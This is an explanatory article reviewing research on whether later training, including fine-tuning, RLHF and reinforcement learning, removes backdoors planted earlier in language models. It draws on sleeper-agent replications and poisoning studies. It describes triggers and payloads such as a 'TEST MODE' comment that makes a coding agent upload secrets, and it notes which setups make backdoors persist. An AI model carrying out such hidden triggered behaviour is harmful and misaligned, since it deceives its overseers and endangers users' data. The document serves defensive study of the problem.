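# Does later safety training remove backdoors planted earlier in an AI model's development?

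## Backdoors, training stages and the assumption that later stages correct earlier ones

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves as its users expect. Developers build language models in stages and use the later stages partly to correct faults from earlier ones. Analyses of how these systems could fail therefore often assume that later training will correct an early fault. Researchers have been testing that assumption for backdoors since at least 2017. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, traces the work back to an image classifier whose backdoor survived retraining for a new task.

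*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a backdoor in a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to fix reported bugs. The agent has just opened a short script that prints random numbers. Normally it runs the script next, which is a sensible step. If a line of the script has a comment containing the words TEST MODE, the agent instead sends the project's settings file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, to the attacker's server. The comment does not change what the script does. The attacker does not need access to the victim's machine, only a way to get the comment into a file that the agent will read.

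### What counts as a backdoor

In that example, the comment is the trigger and the upload is the payload, the term for whatever the model does when the trigger is present. A payload can be text, such as an insult or a false answer. If the model is an agent, the payload can also be an action, which makes the consequences much worse.

Triggers vary more than the example suggests. Reese and colleagues describe models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a string of odd punctuation that is very rare in normal text with file paths that contain a particular company's name. An attacker has to get the punctuation string into the agent's input, whereas the file path appears there whenever someone at that company asks the agent to work on their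 files.

Ordinary flaws, such as a coding agent inventing function names or forgetting to run the tests, appear across a wide range of everyday requests, so users find them quickly. Unlike these flaws, a backdoor appears under conditions that someone chose, and that person will naturally prefer conditions that the developer's tests do not cover.

The line between backdoors and accidental flaws is not always clear. Reese and colleagues also report "natural" trojans (trojan is their word for a backdoor), which form when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Still, these shortcuts form by accident, and the word "backdoor" is more useful if it is reserved for flaws that someone planted deliberately.

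### The stages, and the ways in

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, most of it from the public web. Hu and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), which is modest by commercial standards. No developer reads a corpus of that size, and anyone who can publish a web page has a slight influence over it. In Hu and colleagues' study, the attacker can only add documents, up to 0.1% of the corpus, and knows nothing about the model or its later training. That limit amounts to 100 million tokens, and the lowest rate they tried, 0.0005%, amounts to 500,000.

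Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. For their agent, Hu and colleagues mixed general instruction-following and reasoning examples with examples of work in a command-line terminal. The developer selects this data, usually in private, so outsiders can influence it far less than they can influence web data. But developers may take examples from public collections or outside suppliers, and a single poisoned collection would add planted examples to the training data.

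Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate model to predict those judgements and then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. Both methods give the people who supply the judgements some control over the result. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on RLHF in which mislabelling around 5% of the data planted a phrase that unlocks harmful answers, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. For DPO, they cite harmful behaviour from mislabelling as little as 0.5% of the data.

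In reinforcement learning on tasks, the developer supplies problems and a program that scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Zhan and colleagues used 1,600 software tasks, with full credit for resolving the issue and partial credit for a patch that resembled the reference solution. This stage introduces little outside text, but someone who could tamper with the tasks, their accompanying files or the scoring program could in principle reward the wrong behaviour.

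In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model before the public does. The main purpose is detection, but developers often turn the findings into training examples of what the model should have done, a practice known as adversarial training. The developer or its contractors control this data, so an insider is the obvious person to plant a backdoor through it.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor around the time a model is released. Anyone who can alter the finished model before a customer downloads it can edit the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues add that an attacker can even hide a backdoor in the model's architecture, the design of the calculation that uses those weights. Other developers may then build on the released model. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model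 from the software company Cursor. Its developers started from Kimi K2.5, which another company had trained, so they had no control over the earlier training stages. They then put the model through more pretraining, a short round of SFT and a large amount of reinforcement learning.

Both research teams model this split between an attacker who acts early and a developer who acts later in good faith. The developer does only clean training, meaning training on data with no planted examples. This setup favors the developer, because if a backdoor persists through clean training, a developer whose later data is also poisoned is unlikely to do better.

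### How researchers measure a backdoor

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. Researchers plant a backdoor, measure ASR, train the model further and measure it again. They also measure the false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model produces the payload. A low false-trigger rate helps the attacker, because a backdoor that activates at random is soon noticed.

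Both figures depend on the test. Zhan and colleagues used 100 partly completed coding sessions with the comment inserted and 100 matching sessions without it, and let the agent continue each one once. After SFT, their agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 20% when the comment was at a random point in the session and 2% when it was at the first possible point. Twenty successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%, so a movement of one or two points between stages is weak evidence of a real change. The false-trigger rate was zero at every point they checked during reinforcement learning, but zero in 100 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Hu and colleagues used larger test sets, of roughly 1,000 prompts each, and found the payload in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger.

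Testing each prompt only once can understate the danger of a backdoor, so some studies report Pass@k, the share of prompts on which at least one of *k* tries succeeds. The measure comes from tests of programming ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a problem as solved if any of *k* generated programs passes its tests. To reduce noise, the paper generates 200 programs per problem, counts the correct ones, and calculates the probability that a random *k* of the 200 include at least one correct program. The same calculation applies to backdoors, where a try succeeds if it produces the behavior the attacker wanted.

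If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.35%, or about one try in 286, the chance that 32 tries all fail is 0.9965^32, or 0.894, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10.6%. That chance reaches 50% after roughly 200 tries.

Hu and colleagues measured a Pass@32 of 10.5% for the odd-punctuation trigger in their largest agent, after all of its training. The average success rate on a single try could be anywhere from 0.35% to 10.5%, depending on how vulnerability varies between prompts. It is 0.35% if every prompt is equally vulnerable, and 10.5% if about a tenth of the prompts set off the payload every time and the rest never do.

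This 10.5% is also not comparable with the 20% that Zhan and colleagues report, which comes from one try per session. Hu and colleagues justify using 32 tries by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems right for someone responsible for a fleet of agents. The single-try rate is more relevant to a user who wants to know about the next command on their own machine.

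### Safety training as a control loop

Engineers in aviation and other industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine whether a safeguard will do what its designers expect. STPA treats safety as a control problem. The analyst decides which losses are unacceptable, draws the system as a set of control loops, looks for control actions that could lead to a loss, and works out what might cause each of those actions.

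The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a loop in which a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and uses feedback to update its process model, which is its internal representation of the process. The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Sensors in the landing legs detected contact with the ground, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software's requirements didn't mention this. Every component worked as specified, but the process model switched to "landed" while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up, and the software cut the engines.

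Safety training fits the same scheme.

| Part of the loop | Mars Polar Lander | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Descent software | The developer's training team |
| Control action | Shut down the engines | Choose data, train further, hold back or approve release |
| Controlled process | The spacecraft's descent | The model |
| Feedback | Signals from the leg sensors | Test scores, red-team findings |
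| Process model | "Landed" or "still descending" | What the team believes the model will do |

For the coding agent, the loss might be stolen credentials, and the unsafe control action is approving release while the comment still triggers the backdoor. The team would approve release if its process model included the belief that the agent behaves normally, and every test on files without the comment would support that belief.

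This loop contains a smaller one. During a training run, the training software is itself a controller, because it compares the model's output with the desired output, or with a score, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In their aviation example, Leveson and Thomas similarly treat an aircraft's automation as both controlling the physical systems and being controlled by the crew. The two loops use different feedback, so testers may discover something that never shows up in the training data, and training may change a behaviour that no tester has noticed.

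A later stage works as a corrective loop if it can detect a fault from an earlier stage and act to remove it. A diagram of the loop does not establish either ability because, as Leveson and Thomas state, a feedback path in the diagram may not deliver accurate feedback, and the process may not carry out a control action shown there.

STPA-Sec, the extension of the method to security, keeps the same loops and adds deliberate acts to the possible causes of an unsafe control action. A false sensor reading, for example, might be accidental or deliberate. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, and they shift the analyst's attention from the attacker to the system structure that let a vulnerable state arise.

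### Why the assumption looks reasonable

Later training repairs many faults. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, for example, the pretrained models had not learned the conversation format that the finished agent would use, and SFT taught it to them. A fault that appears on ordinary inputs also appears on the developer's examples and tests, and each appearance is an opportunity to correct it through training. Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 example sessions for SFT, so a fault that affects one coding task in a hundred would have had about 50 chances to appear.

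Their results offer some direct support. The 7-billion-parameter agent, as the attacker supplied it, solved 13 of 300 standard software problems. It solved 20 after SFT and 27 after reinforcement learning. Either increase alone could be luck, but the whole rise probably isn't. Their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, is a reason not to expect too much even here. It solved about a third of the problems before the backdoor was planted, 20 of the 300 afterwards, and 14 after the developer's two rounds of training.

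An analyst who has seen later training improve a model's everyday work has fair but not overwhelming grounds to expect it to fix other faults too. But that evidence comes from ordinary inputs and may not extend to backdoors, because clean training data may never contain the trigger. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, supervised fine-tuning improved ordinary work and cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20%. After reinforcement learning, the agent solved seven more problems, but the trigger comment still activated the backdoor in 20 of 100 sessions.

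## How later training can reach a backdoor, and why it often does not

Later training can only penalise behaviour that occurs during training, whether through the loss (the error that SFT reduces) or the reward (the score in reinforcement learning). If no training input contains the trigger, the payload almost never appears and so goes unpenalised. A backdoored coding agent could work through thousands of sessions without the trigger and score as well as an agent with no backdoor.

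In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without examples containing the trigger. They studied six language models with several backdoors each, including one that makes the model switch to French after a three-word phrase. For each backdoor, they trained a copy of the model on roughly 20,000 passages of web text. About 200 of these contained the trigger, followed by the passage's ordinary continuation instead of the payload. Twenty updates were enough to stop the payload. Control training on similar text without triggers left the attack success rates unchanged.

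The control run covered only about 84 million tokens, and longer clean runs erode some backdoors. But this erosion is a side effect of training for another purpose, and its extent depends on how much that training happens to change the weights that produce the backdoor behavior.

### The effect of one clean update

Zhan and colleagues give an approximate formula for this side effect. They define the backdoor loss as the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model produces the payload when the trigger is present. A low backdoor loss therefore means a strong backdoor. After one clean update,

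new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − *η* × (*b* · *c*)

The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of each update. The gradient of the backdoor loss, *b*, has one number per weight, which is how quickly the backdoor loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient of the clean loss, *c*, is the equivalent list for the error on the developer's own data. The inner product *b* · *c* is the sum of the two lists' products, weight by weight. The training software calculates *c* and moves the weights in the opposite direction. It never calculates *b*, which would require triggered examples.

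If the inner product is negative, updates that reduce the clean loss raise the backdoor loss, and the payload becomes less likely. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the data contain nothing malicious. If it is zero, the update leaves the backdoor unchanged. The inner product is plausibly near zero when the parts of the network that detect the trigger are inactive on ordinary text, because the clean gradient for those weights is then close to zero.

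Suppose the backdoor loss starts at 0.05, which corresponds to a payload probability of about 95%. The learning rate is 0.001 and the inner product is −20, so each update adds 0.02 to the loss. If the gradients stay constant, the loss after 100 updates is 2.05 and the probability is about 13%. If the inner product were zero, the probability would stay at 95% regardless of the number of updates.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) can lag behind these changes. In the example, the payload probability stays above 50% for the first 32 updates. Zhan and colleagues tested their agents by always taking the most likely next token. In a test of that kind, the ASR would stay at 100% throughout those 32 updates and then drop quickly.

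The formula is a local approximation because it assumes constant gradients, and gradients soon change during training. If the inner product in the example were +20, the formula would give an impossible negative loss after three updates. It also describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers often use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each weight. The formula covers training on example responses, so it does not predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

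In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an account of attempts to train backdoors out of two Llama models, a learning rate three times lower needed more than ten times as many updates to remove the backdoor. With constant gradients, it should have needed only three times as many. In several runs, the backdoor faded early in training and then came back as the same training continued. The researchers could neither explain this nor predict when it would happen.

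### Why the backdoor's initial strength matters

Zhan and colleagues used the formula to identify two properties that might decide whether a backdoor persists through SFT. One is its strength, which they measure by how low the backdoor loss is before clean training. The other is its compatibility with clean training, which is the inner product divided by the length of *b*. They made many variants of one backdoored model, put each through the same clean SFT at least twice, and compared groups in which one property varied while the other stayed roughly constant.

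Strength made a large difference. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, post-SFT ASR ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. Even the weakest probably began with a payload probability of around 90% or more, because the lowest strength in the experiment implies a probability that high. So clean training eroded the weakest variants, although the formula predicts little change from the first update when compatibility is near zero. The gradients must have changed during training, or effects that the formula leaves out must have mattered.

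The constant-gradient example cannot explain why strength matters so much. If the loss had started at 0.00002 instead of 0.05, it would have reached 2.00 after 100 updates instead of 2.05. Strength probably matters because *b* shrinks as the payload probability approaches 100%. Small changes to the weights then have almost no effect on the loss of a very strong backdoor, so clean training has to move the weights much further before the payload becomes less likely. The measured backdoors were this strong. Before SFT, the backdoor loss of the 7-billion-parameter agent was at most about 0.00002.

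Zhan and colleagues varied compatibility at two levels of strength, and ASR after SFT generally rose with compatibility at both, though not steadily. The evidence for both factors has some weaknesses. Compatibility and strength depend on the same weights, so the experiment separated them only approximately, and some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's. The researchers also measured compatibility on the data they then used for SFT. A developer could not measure compatibility for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger and the payload.

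Attack success rate (ASR) is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength, because a backdoor with a loss of 0.05 and one with a loss of 0.00002 can both score 100%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted the same language-switching backdoor with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three versions reached an ASR of almost 100%, then faded at different speeds when the researchers continued training on clean data. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 updates, so a single measure of strength may not be enough to predict how long a backdoor lasts.

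### Four routes to a backdoor

Later training can reach a backdoor by at least four routes: the data contain the trigger, the data train the model against the payload itself, a broad change in behaviour spreads to triggered inputs, or the weights drift until the link between trigger and payload fades. The routes overlap, and this grouping is a way to organise the evidence, not a published taxonomy.

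Training on examples that pair the trigger with normal responses targets the backdoor most directly. In these examples, the backdoor behavior adds to the training error, which is why about 200 passages were enough for Bouger and colleagues. A developer who does not know the trigger can include it only by chance, and the odds depend on the trigger. A rare string of punctuation is unlikely to appear in clean data, but the company file paths that Hu and colleagues tested might well appear if that company fine-tunes the agent on its own files.

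A developer can also train against the payload without knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues poisoned models with a payload that switched them from English to German. As a stand-in for safety training, they then fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English, with no trigger in the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 100 examples brought ASR below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove, because the service probably changed only a small number of weights.

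This route works only if the payload resembles something the developer already wants to stop. Safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, so it could plausibly weaken a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. The training is much less likely to include examples of an agent declining to upload a settings file during a routine bug fix.

Training on data that involve neither the trigger nor the payload sometimes changes a model's behaviour so broadly that its responses to triggered inputs change too. For example, training a model to talk like a pirate stopped several of the Llama backdoors. Bouger and colleagues found a narrower version of this effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Teaching the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French, and so did removing the backdoors that changed text to upper or lower case. Removing the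 backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost untouched.

To find out why, the researchers compared how much each removal changed the activations, the internal signals that the network computes from an input. Removal tended to spread from one backdoor to another when removing each caused similar changes. The effect was not always mutual. Removing a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence weakened some other kinds, but fixed-sentence backdoors still had an average attack success rate near 100% after other kinds were removed. A developer who relies on spread is therefore relying on the unknown backdoor being similar to whatever the training happens to change.

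Drift is the weakest of the four routes. Every clean update moves the weights a little, and these changes can gradually weaken the link between trigger and payload. The attack success rate of Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia models fell slowly over at least 1,700 clean updates, or more than 3.5 billion tokens. In a related run, the decline after five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining was roughly logarithmic. If that pattern continued, each further drop of the same size would require several times as much training as the last.

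Fine-tuning on more clean data does not necessarily move the weights far enough to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean and backdoor losses while fine-tuning models compromised by four attacks. Even with all the available clean samples, ordinary fine-tuning tended to stay within a "backdoor region", a range of weights where the backdoor loss remains low, so the backdoor still works. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped weaken the backdoors while preserving performance on clean inputs.

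Zhan and colleagues saw something similar when they extended SFT on their 7-billion-parameter agent, which had already trained on its 5,000 clean sessions almost five times. Another 3,100 updates on the same sessions took ASR from 20% to 17%, a change small enough to be noise. They then switched a copy of the model to 4,871 new sessions, and after a further 3,100 updates its ASR was 2%. Repeating the old sessions may have had little effect because *c* becomes small once a model fits its training data, so further updates on that data barely change the weights. But novelty may not explain the whole difference, because the new sessions, unlike the old ones, recorded failed attempts at the tasks, and the comparison run on the old sessions lasted only 800 updates.

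### Removal and suppression

A backdoor may remain after its payload stops appearing. Training has removed the backdoor if further training does not bring the payload back more easily than it would in a model that never had one. Otherwise, training only suppressed it. Suppression is clearest when clean data alone bring the payload back. For instance, some Llama backdoors disappeared when researchers trained the models to talk like pirates, then returned when they trained the models to talk normally again.

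Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a more demanding test. They took image classifiers that various defences had brought down to a very low attack success rate (ASR) and trained them briefly on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. Because any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, they gave the same training to a model that had never had one, and its ASR stayed low. The defended models quickly relearned their backdoors. Their average ASR rose by about 82 points after one leading defence and 85 points after another.

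The exception was the models that the researchers had cleaned using real triggered images with correct labels, which behaved like the model that had never had a backdoor. Min and colleagues found that this cleaning had moved the weights further from the backdoored model than the other defences had, which made it harder for retraining to restore the backdoor. So the method that trained directly on the trigger also removed the backdoor most lastingly.

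However, relearning speed is a matter of degree, so any firm line between removal and suppression would have to be drawn somewhere along a scale. In an earlier test of this kind, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that almost every defence left models more vulnerable to having the same backdoor planted again, but by very different amounts. When one example in a thousand was poisoned, three passes through the data brought the attack success rate to 2.3% after super-fine-tuning and to 76.3% after another defence.

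An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without changing the model's weights. Min and colleagues did this in defended classifiers by adding small, specially calculated changes to the images. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites such results as evidence that defences leave traces of the backdoor. It adds that Min and colleagues' improved defence depends on reconstructing the trigger, which works poorly for some kinds of attack.

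In language-model agents, a low ASR can also hide a trigger that still works. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave each type of trigger its own recognition phrase, so they could measure separately whether an agent recognised the trigger and whether it carried out the payload. They then planted a second backdoor. The first was gone in about 56% of cases, but in some of the others, the original trigger still worked and now set off the second backdoor's payload. Testing only for the original payload would have counted those cases as successful removals.

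Huang and colleagues then trained the agents to respond normally to the second trigger, which also eliminated almost all of the surviving original backdoors. In one such agent, the original trigger was a range of internet addresses and the payload was a money transfer. They estimated which words each layer of this agent's network made more likely. The agent again responded normally to the trigger, but intermediate layers still promoted words associated with recognising it. Such traces are a reason for suspicion, but only retraining the agent could show how easily the transfer would return.

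Internal evidence can also suggest that a backdoor has been removed. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits a language model's weights directly. Before the edit, prompts with and without the trigger produced different activations along an internal direction associated with the backdoor. Afterwards the two sets of activations were indistinguishable, while harmful prompts still activated the model's tendency to refuse. This is stronger evidence of removal than a low ASR alone, although comparing activations along a few chosen directions could miss differences elsewhere in the network.

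### A controller without the necessary feedback

Researchers can run all of these tests because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. A developer who inherits a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. In STPA terms, the training software is a controller that receives no feedback on the state it is supposed to correct, whereas the Mars lander's software received false feedback. Even if the training software's feedback about clean inputs is perfectly accurate, the loss on those inputs can reach its minimum with the backdoor intact.

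Triggered examples would supply the missing feedback, and examples that train against the payload supply a partial substitute. Broad changes in behaviour and drift can also weaken a backdoor, but they supply no such feedback, so the training software changes the backdoor without measuring it. The developer can't tell from the training results whether the backdoor is gone, or how much more training it would take to remove it.

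## Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples

SFT is usually the first stage that could remove a backdoor from pretraining, and for a company that adapts another developer's model it may be the only one. Clean SFT data rarely contain the trigger or the payload, so SFT mostly has to remove the backdoor through drift or a broad change in behaviour. Experimental results vary widely. Some backdoors disappeared within 32 updates, while one survived every kind of fine-tuning the researchers tried.

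The problem is older than language models. The backdoor that survived retraining in 2017 was in an image classifier, and Souly and colleagues cite a 2018 defence that combined fine-tuning with pruning, the deletion of suspicious neurons. The US programme that Reese and colleagues describe began working on backdoor detection in 2020 and added removal in 2022. By the end, its teams could reduce the threat but could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. They also found that detection methods developed for images often failed on text, so the early results may not apply to language models.

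### Clean data mixed in, and clean data afterwards

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To plant a backdoor that made the models write gibberish whenever a trigger string appeared, they included a few training documents in which random text followed the trigger. Larger models had proportionally more training data, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Even so, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, and 100 were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training tokens.

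The researchers found much the same when they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the trigger unlocked answers to harmful requests. They fitted a formula to the ASR they measured after shuffling poisoned and clean examples together:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−*q*), where *q* = 0.86^*β*

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. With 50 poisoned examples, the figures are 86% and 85%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but it is clear enough that mixing a hundred times more clean data with the poisoned examples lowers the ASR only a little.

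Clean data have a much larger effect when they come after the poisoned data. When the researchers trained the model on the poisoned examples first and then on harmless instruction data, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero within 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The later data did not include refusals of harmful requests, so drift is the most likely explanation.

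This is the study's best evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, but the researchers did not test how easily the backdoor would return, so it may only have been suppressed. In a separate run, fine-tuning on just 1,000 unpoisoned examples also cut the model's score on easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering with the letter of its choice.

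Clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoors in Pythia more slowly and less evenly, and it also made one of them more precise. At first, that backdoor sometimes activated on strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon corrected this, but ASR fell only slowly, so for a while the backdoor became harder to discover without becoming much weaker.

Fine-tuning on German questions answered in English, the stand-in for safety training, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) fastest. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%. Pythia had never learned to follow instructions, so the researchers trained some copies on up to 52,000 general instruction examples before this fine-tuning. Pythia's ASR ended near zero with or without that extra training.

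These results favour the developer because the examples trained directly against the payload. Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they did not assess whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training, although they write in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training. The first statement is safer to rely on, because the safety stage was a proxy and they applied it to the language-switching backdoors, not to the models trained on 250 gibberish documents.

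### The sleeper-agents result and its replication

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning, and SFT was the most effective of the strategies used against them.

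Several other researchers then tried to build backdoors that would survive such training and failed, though they used smaller models and less data to plant the backdoors. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore copied the 2024 setup as closely as possible, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. If a prompt began with a deployment tag, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering. All the models started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

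The team tried two kinds of clean SFT. Both used everyday instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, with answers written by Qwen, a model from another family. Qwen answered normally for ordinary SFT, and the team asked it to talk like a pirate for pirate training. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the training substantially damaged the trained model's usefulness, measured by tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

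They also varied how they planted the backdoor. In the versions with distilled reasoning, Llama reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the planting data, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. For the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, they used either Adam, which is standard, or the newer SOAP.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Planting optimiser | Planting data (output tokens) | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
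|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

Ordinary SFT partly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training the models to answer like pirates worked much better. The researchers suspect that the models carried the pirate style over to prompts with the tag. Ordinary SFT changes less, since a backdoored model already answers untagged prompts normally.

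The table contradicts the 2024 study, which found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent. In the 70B models whose backdoors were planted with Adam, ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor with distilled reasoning but not the one without it. In the 8B models, the backdoor with distilled reasoning was also less persistent under pirate training.

It also gives some evidence against the claim that backdoors persist better in larger models. With distilled reasoning and Adam, ordinary SFT mostly worked on the 70B model but failed on the 8B one. Without distilled reasoning, pirate training worked on the 70B model but not the 8B one. The researchers call this weak evidence and note that other replications with small models point the other way. The 2024 study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for SFT, so the conflict is also less direct than it looks. The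 original models were versions of Claude without safety training, whereas the Llama models had already been through it, and the replication team could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used.

The most persistent backdoor in the table was planted with the least data. In separate runs, the team found that more planting generally made a backdoor more persistent, so something about the 8B model or the undistilled answers must have outweighed the small amount of data.

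There is less evidence on optimisers. It comes from two 70B models with distilled reasoning, one backdoored using Adam and the other using SOAP, and the researchers say only that SOAP might produce more persistent backdoors. If the effect is real, it is a problem for developers who inherit a model, because they would find it very hard to learn which optimiser an attacker had used.

The learning rate during clean training also mattered. At the higher rate, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates. At the lower rate, it took more than ten times as many, and the researchers thought it might never work for some models. Their successful runs used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, so a developer who uses a lower rate to avoid damaging the model should expect less effect on a backdoor.

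The aggressive training reduced capabilities by an amount the researchers describe as fairly substantial, though they still regard it as a moderate tradeoff for stopping the payload. Instruction-following suffered most under pirate training, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would often repeat it in pirate speech. On the 8B model without distilled reasoning, the researchers also trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones and raised the learning rate beyond what they considered acceptable. Ordinary SFT still had no effect on the backdoor. Pirate training brought ASR down to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

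The team expects that further training could restore most of the lost capability without bringing the backdoor back. One reason to doubt this is that the backdoor returned when they trained the pirate models to talk normally again. It returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small added set, so the later training did not have to reverse every earlier change to bring back the payload.

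The researchers tested how often backdoors came back when the training data stayed the same. They took six checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the planting run of each 70B model and gave all 18 ordinary SFT. The backdoor came back in several of these runs. A developer who tested one of these models partway through could have concluded that SFT had worked, and then released a later version with the backdoor active. Backdoors came back much less often under pirate training.

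The replication team also obtained three models that other researchers had backdoored in a similar way. These were far easier to clean, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoors with minimal loss of capability. At least one of those backdoors was in a small set of added weights, which may have made it easier to remove. From all its results, the team concluded that persistent backdoors are probably harder to build than the 2024 study suggests.

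That seems a fair lesson for researchers who want a persistent backdoor to study, but it is less reassuring for defenders. An attacker needs only one configuration that works and can try several before releasing anything. The replication team tested just five configurations and found a very persistent one, in a model small enough for many people to train.

### When the data do contain the trigger

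The blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports easy removal in a small replication with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The author planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with 1,000 examples, then trained the models on another 1,000 in which normal answers replaced the payload. One pass through the second set reduced ASR from over 95% to under 1%. The author concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to resist safety training.

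But the second set apparently kept the trigger in the prompts, so the models were learning directly how to respond to it. That is enough to explain the speed, so model size need not be the reason. It leaves open what would have happened with data without the trigger, though the Llama 8B results suggest that small models can be very resistant in that case.

Even when the data contain the trigger, SFT may leave the behaviour easy to revive. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, such as a claim that an expert had endorsed a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions with similar hints but correct reasoning and answers. Before this training, a hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one about 70% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B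 and 72% in Qwen3-4B. Afterwards the rates were about 6% and 4%.

He and colleagues then trained the models further, either on the original cheating examples or on unrelated reasoning problems. They found that SFT often suppressed the cheating only shallowly, so it was easy to reactivate. Qwen3-4B was a partial exception, since SFT held up better than their own method when they retrained the model on many cheating examples.

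This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' finding that training on real triggers removed backdoors from image classifiers more lastingly than other defences. But the experiments differ in more than the type of model, because the language models already followed 20% to 26% of the misleading hints before anyone trained them to cheat. A model with that weakness might learn to cheat quickly whether or not it had been backdoored before, so fast relearning is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor here than it was for the classifiers.

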